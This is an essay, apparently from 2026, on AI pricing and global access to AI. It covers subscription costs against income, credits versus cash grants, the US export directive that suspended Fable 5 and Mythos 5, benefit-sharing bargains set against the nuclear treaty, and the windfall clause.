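A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4% of an income of $5,000 a month and 4% of an income of $500. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites the World Bank's finding that one person in ten lives below its poverty line, the equivalent of $3 a day. The subscription would take 22% of an income at that line, which is about $91 a month.

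The true share is higher, because the Bank's line is set by what $3 a day would buy in the United States. Where food and rent cost a third as much, a person at the line has about $30 a month at the ordinary exchange rate, and a subscription charged in dollars costs about two thirds of that.

To take the same 0.4% of income from everyone, a company would charge $2 a month to the person on $500 and 37 cents to the person at the poverty line, even before adjusting for purchasing power. For 37 cents, a developer could buy one coding step from GPT-6.2 Astra or about 60 from DeepSeek outside peak hours. Few people that poor will buy tokens themselves, but a charity or local business could build a service for them at that price. Whether it can do so may depend on the price difference between the two models.

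Some companies have introduced cheaper plans for poorer countries. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at about $4.60 a month, compared with $20 for its Plus plan, and Google followed in December with a plan under $5, according to the news site iAfrica. For someone on $500 a month, ChatGPT Go costs 0.9% of income, while Plus would cost 4%. The cheaper plan still takes more than twice the share of income that Plus takes from someone on $5,000, which is 0.4%.

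Google's Indian plan is no longer much of a national discount. The Tech Outlook's *Google AI Plus Plan Now Starts at $4.99/Month, Down From $7.99* reports that Google charges 399 rupees in India, after an introductory price of 199 rupees. In June 2026 Google cut the American price but not the Indian one. 9to5Google (2026) gives the new price as $4.99 "or local equivalent". Americans now pay about as much as Indians, although most Indians earn far less. The American price cut is welcome, but it removes most of the adjustment for income.

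It is harder to tell whether the cheap plans have reached new people. iAfrica describes India as one of the fastest-growing groups of AI users, but that growth includes everyone on a free account, and some subscribers to the cheap plans would have paid more. Subscriber numbers by plan and country would be much better evidence, especially alongside a comparison of similar countries with and without a cheap plan.

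Even a company's complete records would give a biased picture of who uses AI. The company can count its accounts by country, but several people may share one account, and one person may have several. It can't count people who use its open models on computers it doesn't run. Company data will therefore tend to undercount use where people rely on open models or on services that other businesses have built.

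### Where price and safety meet

Safeguards also use computing power. Suppose a company checks every coding step with a small classifier that costs as much per token read as GPT-6 Luna. Reading the step's 25,000 tokens would cost a quarter of a cent, which adds 0.7% to the cost of a step on GPT-6.2 Astra but 56% to a step on Luna. Because free users get the cheap models, a company could respond with weaker checks or lower free limits. A firm that hosts an open model can skip the check and charge less, which puts pressure on companies that pay for checks.

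Verification for security work also has a price, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts individuals on free plans. Anthropic lets developers apply without a monthly subscription by setting up pay-as-you-go billing, but even that may deter an unpaid maintainer in a poor country.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge approved users differently for their restricted models. Anthropic launched the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 in June at the same price, and CloudZero reports that the 5.2 versions also share a price list. OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written for GPT-6 Cyber, its restricted security model, so one coding step costs 90 cents, two and a half times as much as on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model may cost more to run, but OpenAI has already vetted the people who pay this price, so the extra charge does little to keep attackers out, and it reduces how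 much code a defender can afford to check. OpenAI's restricted life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, so vetting doesn't have to come with a surcharge.

High prices mostly exclude people with little money, even though the resulting drop in use can look like caution. A criminal who expects a large ransom can afford to pay. The roughly $1,000 of computing that Ament and colleagues spent on each Firefox attack would be a small expense for a gang, but a student who wants to protect a free program might struggle to pay it. Prices do deter some abuse, such as spam. Someone sending millions of messages earns very little from each one, so even a small charge can make the scheme unprofitable. But prices are a poor defence against the rare, very profitable or very destructive attacks that companies give as their reason for restricting models.

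A company can also cut prices and tighten restrictions at the same time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI combined the lower price with stricter cyber safeguards, which it said might hinder some research into software flaws and some security testing. Most customers simply paid less, but security researchers without special approval also got a model that may be less useful for their work.

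### Credits and cash

Companies sometimes give other people credits, which can be spent only on the company's own models. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security gives out credits of this kind. The company planned to begin with a small number of large grants to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate that work in ways other projects could copy, and make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Through Project Glasswing it had also given $4 million directly to open-source security organisations.

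A credit is worth its face value only to someone who would have bought the same thing anyway. At Fable 5.2's price, $35 million in credits pays for about 97 million coding steps, which is a lot of scanning and patch writing. But a project that could do the job with DeepSeek's model would need only a sixtieth of the money, and credits don't let it spend the difference on something else, as cash would.

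Cash would also pay for people to review patches, and open-source projects are short of reviewers. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the $4 million in donations would pay for 40 reviewers for a year, and $35 million would pay for 350. Credits can reduce the reviewers' work if the model tests its own patches thoroughly, but can increase it if the model produces patches faster than volunteers can read them.

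Credits cost the giver less than their face value. If Anthropic spends 40 cents on computing for each dollar it charges, a hypothetical figure, $35 million in credits costs it $14 million. The recipients also become used to Claude and may later pay for it. For these reasons, $35 million in credits and $4 million in cash should not be added together and reported as $39 million. Recipients need not refuse credits for this reason, since a company may well give more when giving costs it less.

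The company can also change what a credit buys. When Anthropic cut its price by 20%, each remaining dollar of credit bought 25% more tokens. A price rise would make each dollar buy fewer. A pledge of a fixed number of tokens on the best current model would protect recipients from price rises, while cash would let them change suppliers.

Credits have one safety advantage over cash, because Anthropic can apply its usual safeguards to the work and stop the work if someone misuses the model. It has no such control over how recipients spend cash, although a grant to a well-known software foundation carries little risk.

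### Whether falling prices are enough

Some people expect competition to spread the benefits of AI without any pledge, because rivals keep cutting prices. There is good evidence that prices fall for any fixed level of ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which had cost more than $20 per million tokens read. By November the stronger Fable 5.2 cost $8. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did better than its larger V4 Pro on every measure in DeepakNess's comparison. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens written in April, according to Willison, and V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 outside peak hours in September, 83% less.

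Competition seems to have caused some of these cuts. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in the summer, one day before DeepSeek released an improved Flash model, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The timing could be a coincidence, but both companies were selling cheap models to the same developers. OpenAI had not pledged to cut the price.

The price of the best available model rose in 2026. In April Willison listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, and GPT-6.2 Astra now costs $8 and $40. Google charged $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and now charges $4 and $20 for Argon and Carbon. The new models are much better, so customers may still get more for their money. But someone who could only just afford the best model in April can't afford it in December. The poorest users benefit from getting the capabilities richer users had some months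 earlier, but they always remain behind.

Companies can also reverse a price cut. Google doubled the price of Argon and Carbon on 1 December, when an introductory offer ended. It had announced the change in advance, and it plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for its small model in April and more than twice that for a later, better one by September. A business that plans around a low price is protected from such changes only if it uses an open model and can move to another host.

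Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use two inventions to illustrate when competition works. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations. The instrument spread only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated his own version in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its 1959 patent on the three-point seat belt without paying. In the forceps case, an independent rival did end the monopoly, which supports the argument for competition, but people waited generations for one. AI companies' customers wait much less because rivals are currently only months behind, but that depends on other developers continuing to catch up. The seat belt resembles open weights more than free use, because other carmakers could copy the design at no cost to Volvo, whereas every free answer costs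 an AI company money.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that the opportunity to benefit doesn't satisfy it alone. A cheap subscription doesn't meet that claim in a village where nobody can use it. Two billion people have no internet access, so price cuts, free plans and credits don't reach them directly, though they might benefit through a clinic or school that has a connection.

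Their argument from human rights is more modest than their overall claim. It is strongest where people lack essentials such as food, health care and education. They accept that the argument loses force once those needs are met, so it supports getting a reliable, inexpensive model into a rural clinic much more strongly than giving everyone the $200 plan. Prices have fallen enough that many clinics can afford the model itself, but they also need a connection, equipment and staff to use it, and AI companies' price lists don't include those costs.

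## Access across borders

People who can afford a model may still lose access to it because of where they live or their citizenship. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two American models, and the company complied the same day by cutting off Americans as well. Some researchers and governments instead want to offer access to countries that accept limits on dangerous AI.

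### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

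The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It has no such provision for hospitals or banks in allied countries.

On the same day, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It planned to expand much further abroad, but a US government order superseded that plan ten days later.

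### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a US government directive on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as suspending access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Security professionals have to prove their identity when they apply for looser safeguards, but most people with an ordinary chatbot account never do. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

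Some organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use an older version, Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

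If those tests are right, the technique added almost no risk, and withdrawing the models kept very little from foreign attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government gave the company no detailed reasons in its letter and published none at the time. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

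The political effect abroad was much larger. Some Europeans had already worried about an American "kill switch" for AI, and Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the withdrawal confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

### The law behind the directive

Export controls usually start from a Commerce Department list of products, software and technologies that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This helps explain how the directive could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

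The department can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that it has often sent such "is-informed" letters about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The letter to Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an is-informed letter. It was unusual because it applied to every foreigner in the world, whereas earlier letters had named particular customers.

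The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

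Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services. But that regulation concerns specific countries, and the letter also covered Canadians and Germans.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters don't think the department already has it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the department has said that potential access is not a release. The department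 might have put the models on its public list instead, but the category meant for model weights belonged to a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, so a court may never have to decide whether the directive was within those powers.

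Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. A private letter gives other developers no standard to meet and invites suspicion about the government's motives. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out.

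### Who got access back

Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let the company give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The letter also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The company then restored the model to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The public still had no access anywhere to Fable 5, which has much stricter safeguards.

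The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of more than two weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the version users got back is slightly more restrictive.

Foreign members of Glasswing still didn't have Mythos 5, but Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. On 2 July Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the world's most powerful models and criticising Europe for not having a strong AI industry. That criticism is a weak argument for withholding a defensive tool, because lacking an AI industry doesn't make a European hospital's software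 any safer.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI received a request rather than a directive. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The staggered release was reportedly meant to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. TechSpot found no clear criteria for who qualified.

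The request held back the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest model, and Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. There may have been a security case for delaying Sol, the flagship, but the case for delaying Terra was much weaker. The public already had a model of similar ability, so the delay mainly kept people from getting a lower price.

OpenAI cooperated with the process but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It expected cooperation to be the quickest route to a wide release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was public by August.

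The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The Center calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and this criticism is largely fair. Although no law obliged OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, two weeks earlier the government had forced a rival to withdraw its two best models with a single letter, and any company would weigh that before refusing a request.

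Foreign customers are in a worse position than American ones under such a system. American customers can lobby their own government, sue it or vote against it. A Brazilian bank that depends on the same model can do little about the decision and can't read the rules that led to it.

### How Europe and India fared with Mythos

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months for access to a Mythos model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the European Commission offering access to OpenAI's new model.

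Anthropic made the offer after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have working access. The June directive interrupted an offer that ENISA had not yet been able to use, so Constantin's article is not quite accurate in describing the agency as cut off by it.

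On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported.

The Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that nobody knows whether this pressure led to the agreement. If it did, the EU got access partly because it has a large market and the power to regulate Anthropic, advantages that most countries lack.

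India gained access earlier, but on a small scale. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the June expansion included fewer than ten Indian organisations, in government and business, and that nobody has disclosed their names. In the preceding weeks, India's IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, had held meetings to seek access. The government has also sought "sovereign hosting" of Anthropic's models, which generally means running them inside the country under its control.

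The newspaper lists 13 other countries in the expansion: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The list is incomplete, because Anthropic counted more than 15 countries. The company had a defensible reason for its choices, since it looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and those cluster in rich countries. It estimates that a successful attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, so users elsewhere benefit from the repairs. But the repairs don't help a ministry in Ghana that wants to check software it wrote itself.

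Access is also of limited use without people who can act on the findings. A security agency with three engineers would soon have a backlog of reports, as the open-source maintainers do. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) therefore treats access to frontier AI and institutional capacity together.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that developers have already published in open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent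 misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The American directive treated a foreigner's use of a model on an American server as an export, whereas the Chinese draft would leave remote use alone and control the transfer of restricted models to machines abroad. Under the Chinese draft, an office worker in Jakarta could keep using a Chinese chatbot as before, but an Indonesian company might need Beijing's approval to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers.

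This matters most to countries that rely on Chinese open weights, because Beijing could slow or stop the supply of new versions. The simplified licences suggest that it doesn't intend to end open releases, though officials can still refuse a licence.

### Proposals to trade access for restraint

The exclusions of 2026 came from one government or company deciding alone. In another tradition, access is one side of a bargain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possibilities into three groups. Rich countries and companies could share the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data, widen access to finished AI systems, or transfer part of the money that AI earns.

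They also distinguish three motives for sharing. Some people want economic growth and development to include poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to decide their own technological future. Governments may also have geopolitical aims, such as winning partners for their approach to AI governance.

These motives favour different kinds of sharing, so governments can agree on "sharing the benefits" and still want incompatible things. A cheap subscription to an American model could help a Kenyan clinic within a week, but it would not make Kenya more independent. Building a data centre and training engineers would, but that takes years. A government seeking influence has reason to prefer help it can withdraw, because the threat of withdrawal gives it influence, while a country seeking self-determination will want help that nobody can withdraw.

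The table compares what a recipient would get from each kind of sharing, and how much control the supplier would keep.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend it on its own priorities | Stop future payments |
| Use of a hosted model | Use the model from day to day | Cut off access within hours |
| Chips and data centres | Run and train models at home | Withhold new chips and spare parts |
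| Model weights | Run, study and alter the model indefinitely | Withhold later versions |
| A vote on the rules | Influence who gets access and why | Refuse to follow the outcome |

The first two rows mostly share benefits, while the last three also share power, because recipients can continue, or have a say, if the supplier changes its mind. Glasswing's foreign members could use a model but had no vote, so a letter from Washington could end their plans for Mythos 5. Sovereign hosting, which India has requested, would give it some of what the fourth row describes, depending on whether Anthropic could still switch the model off.

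Safety makes the last rows difficult, because a supplier's power to cut off a model makes access less reliable for the recipient but also lets the supplier stop misuse. To address this, researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed a framework that combines redistribution, capacity-building and non-proliferation, meaning limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Countries have a reason to accept limits if they share in the gains, and suppliers can share more with a country whose institutions can protect what it receives.

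Other proposals set stricter conditions on access. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and prevent countries outside the coalition from undercutting them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether a country supervises AI properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

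Such a scheme works only if access is worth more to a country than complying costs it. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion a year from the best hosted models and $8.5 billion from free open models that are half a year older. Joining is then worth only the $1.5 billion difference, so the country would accept safety rules that cost it $1 billion a year but not rules that cost $2 billion. If it also believed it had a one-in-three chance of losing access despite complying, the expected reward would fall to $1 billion, and it would gain nothing from accepting even the cheaper rules.

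The June directive's effects outlasted the month, because foreign governments now have good reason to discount any American promise of access. That makes it harder for Washington to get restraint in exchange for access. Strong open models also make such promises less valuable, which reduces what either side can achieve unless the bargain also includes something a country can't download, such as chips.

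### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of these schemes often point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five states as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agree to help spread it. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

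The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well by one measure, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme surely explain part of this. Almost every state has joined the treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

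Giving countries nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons has a mixed record. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Miller (2017) argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that energy programmes also expose a country to detection and the threat of sanctions, which offsets the added technical ability. Both can be right, since help may make a bomb easier to build but riskier to attempt. A similar bargain over AI needs monitoring and credible penalties as well as shared technology.

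The comparison with nuclear material fails first on inspection. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and they treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. If some goes missing, the measured amount no longer matches the records. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Many proposals therefore focus on large clusters of AI chips, which inspectors could count, although a chip count doesn't show what the chips are computing.

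Peaceful and military nuclear technology also differ physically. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a country has to enrich reactor fuel further to make a weapon, and inspectors can look for that work. By contrast, an AI model that finds a security flaw for a hospital's engineers can find the same flaw for an extortionist without modification.

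The two cases also differ in who must be restrained. The nuclear treaty restrains governments, because hardly anyone else could build a bomb. But a criminal gang can use an open AI model, and companies rather than governments hold the weights of the strongest models, so a government that signed an AI treaty would first have to control its own companies.

An AI bargain modelled on the treaty would also offer recipients a smaller reward and leave them more dependent on the supplier. The reward would be smaller because a country can download a model that trails the frontier by months, which it can't do with a reactor. Recipients would be more dependent because a supplier can cut off a hosted model the same day. A country that buys a reactor keeps it, and if the supplier stops delivering fuel, the plant can usually run until the next refuelling, often a year or more away. Sharing weights would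 remove this dependence, but suppliers would lose the control that makes the exchange attractive to them.

### The charge of dependence

In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister and later foreign minister, made the best-known criticism of the nuclear bargain, that it let a few states keep weapons while denying them to everyone else. Critics in poorer countries see a similar danger in accepting limits on AI development in exchange for access. The countries that already lead would write the safety rules, exempt their own laboratories in practice and decide who had complied. Countries that joined would get access to AI but lose the chance to build their own.

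The criticism is stronger for AI than it was for electricity from reactors. A country that builds its schools, courts and hospitals around one foreign model also accepts the supplier's choices about languages, politics and which requests to allow. If the supplier later raises its price or changes its rules, switching to another model could take years. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) therefore gives a central place to African data, computing infrastructure and skills.

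One reply is that most countries cannot achieve full independence in AI, so their practical choice is between dependent access and hardly any. Few governments could pay to build a frontier model, and a cheap foreign one can do a lot of good in the meantime. This argument is persuasive for a clinic that needs a translation tool next month, but less so as a reason for a country to give up the right to develop AI later. That is a separate concession and should be compensated separately.

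Another reply is that competition between suppliers protects recipients. The United States has set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, under an executive order of July 2025. The same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. A government that can choose between them can bargain, and India has some room to do so because it can deal with Anthropic while its companies use Chinese open weights. But small countries can easily end up tied to one side, especially if each supplier makes loyalty a condition. Having two possible suppliers also gives little protection if both tighten controls at the same time, as Washington did in June and Beijing proposed to do in October.

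The best answer to the charge would be to change the terms. An agreement could promise notice before any cut-off, let recipients keep a copy of an older model that is no longer dangerous by current standards, and give them votes in the body that judges compliance. A three-month notice period would have spared most foreign users the disruption of June. But it would also have delayed the government's response if the threat had been real, so a workable agreement would need an emergency exception, and someone other than the supplier would have to judge when it applies.

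### What states have agreed and funded

Governments have so far agreed mostly on institutions and aims. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to closing digital divides and to international cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

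India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that same month, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, which emphasised spreading AI's benefits. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, also voluntary, promotes access to basic AI resources. During the summit Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI.

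None of these texts gives any country a right to use a frontier model, and none requires a country to give anything up in return. They didn't help foreign users in June 2026, less than four months after the summit declaration, when one of its endorsers ordered a company to shut out every foreigner.

Funding for sharing AI across borders has lagged behind declarations of support. At the New Delhi summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to build skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. Divided among the two billion people without internet access, that would be $1.50 each. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France launched Current AI, a partnership with other governments, foundations and companies, which started with $400 million for AI in the public interest.

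India has also spent its own money. By early 2026 its national AI programme was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The largest American companies own far more chips, and India still has to import them. But an Indian start-up can train a modest model on these chips without asking a foreign company for access, and it would have lost none of that work on 12 June.

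## The windfall clause

A company can also share what its models earn without letting anyone else use them. Under a proposed windfall clause, an AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large.

### From a principle to a contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom ended his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with what he called the common good principle. In a 2019 talk, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe summarised it as the view that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The book also mentions the windfall clause, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *FHI Report*, the online post that announced O'Keefe's fuller proposal.

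The principle doesn't say who owes what to whom. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) tried to turn it into a contract. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and OpenAI was one of their funders. An AI company would sign the contract with a "distributor", a body that would receive the money and spend it for the public. The contract would bind the company even if its later managers opposed it.

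The company has to sign before any developer has a serious prospect of such profits. At that stage the promise costs little, because each company will probably never have to keep it. A company that already expected to earn trillions would also expect to have to pay. O'Keefe and his co-authors made the proposal tentatively, writing that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

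Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's later case for sharing technology gives one moral reason for such a contract. They argue that inventions grow out of a "global tree of knowledge", the shared work of many people over a long time, so people who never worked for the inventor have a claim on the results. That supports paying something, but it doesn't show whether the right share is 1% or 50%.

### How much a company would owe

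The windfall function sets the share of profits a company owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues express the whole corporate group's profits before income tax as a proportion of gross world product, the total output of all countries in that year. They use a proportion rather than a fixed sum because a trillion-dollar profit would mean much less in an economy ten times the size of today's.

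Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, in which each rate applies only to the profits inside its own bracket.

| Profits as a share of world product | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

If p is the company's profit as a share of world product, the payment W(p), also as a share of world product, is:

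- W(p) = 0 when p is at most 0.1%
- W(p) = 0.01 × (p − 0.1%) when p is between 0.1% and 1%
- W(p) = 0.009% + 0.2 × (p − 1%) when p is between 1% and 10%
- W(p) = 1.809% + 0.5 × (p − 10%) when p is above 10%

World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would start to owe money once its yearly profit passed 0.1% of that, or $120 billion. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, exceeded the 0.1% threshold, while Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world product. The AI boom has since pushed other companies above the threshold. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, earned about $140 billion before tax in its financial year to January 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $160 billion in 2025.

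| Company | Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Far below $120 billion | $0 | 0% |
| Nvidia | About $140 billion | About $0.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Alphabet | About $160 billion | About $0.4 billion | 0.3% |
| A company earning 1% of world product | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| A company earning 2% of world product | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
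| A company earning 5% of world product | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% |

By design, the schedule would therefore require almost no payment at today's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of world product. They included a 1% rate below that level so that companies would get used to paying small sums and distributors to spending them. Early payments would also make it harder for a signatory to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

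Under these brackets, a company keeps part of every extra dollar it earns, so it has no reason to hold its profits just under a threshold. But a company that makes $1.2 trillion a year pays less than 1% of it, which is a small return to the public. The numbers were meant only as a starting point, and the threshold for the 20% rate could easily be lowered.

### Why directors may sign

Directors of an American company generally have to act in its shareholders' interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that giving away hundreds of billions of dollars would not breach that duty. They rely mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

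Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, even when the benefits are hard to measure. The courts do require gifts to be reasonable, and their rough guide is the federal cap on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income. O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, and the companies won all seven.

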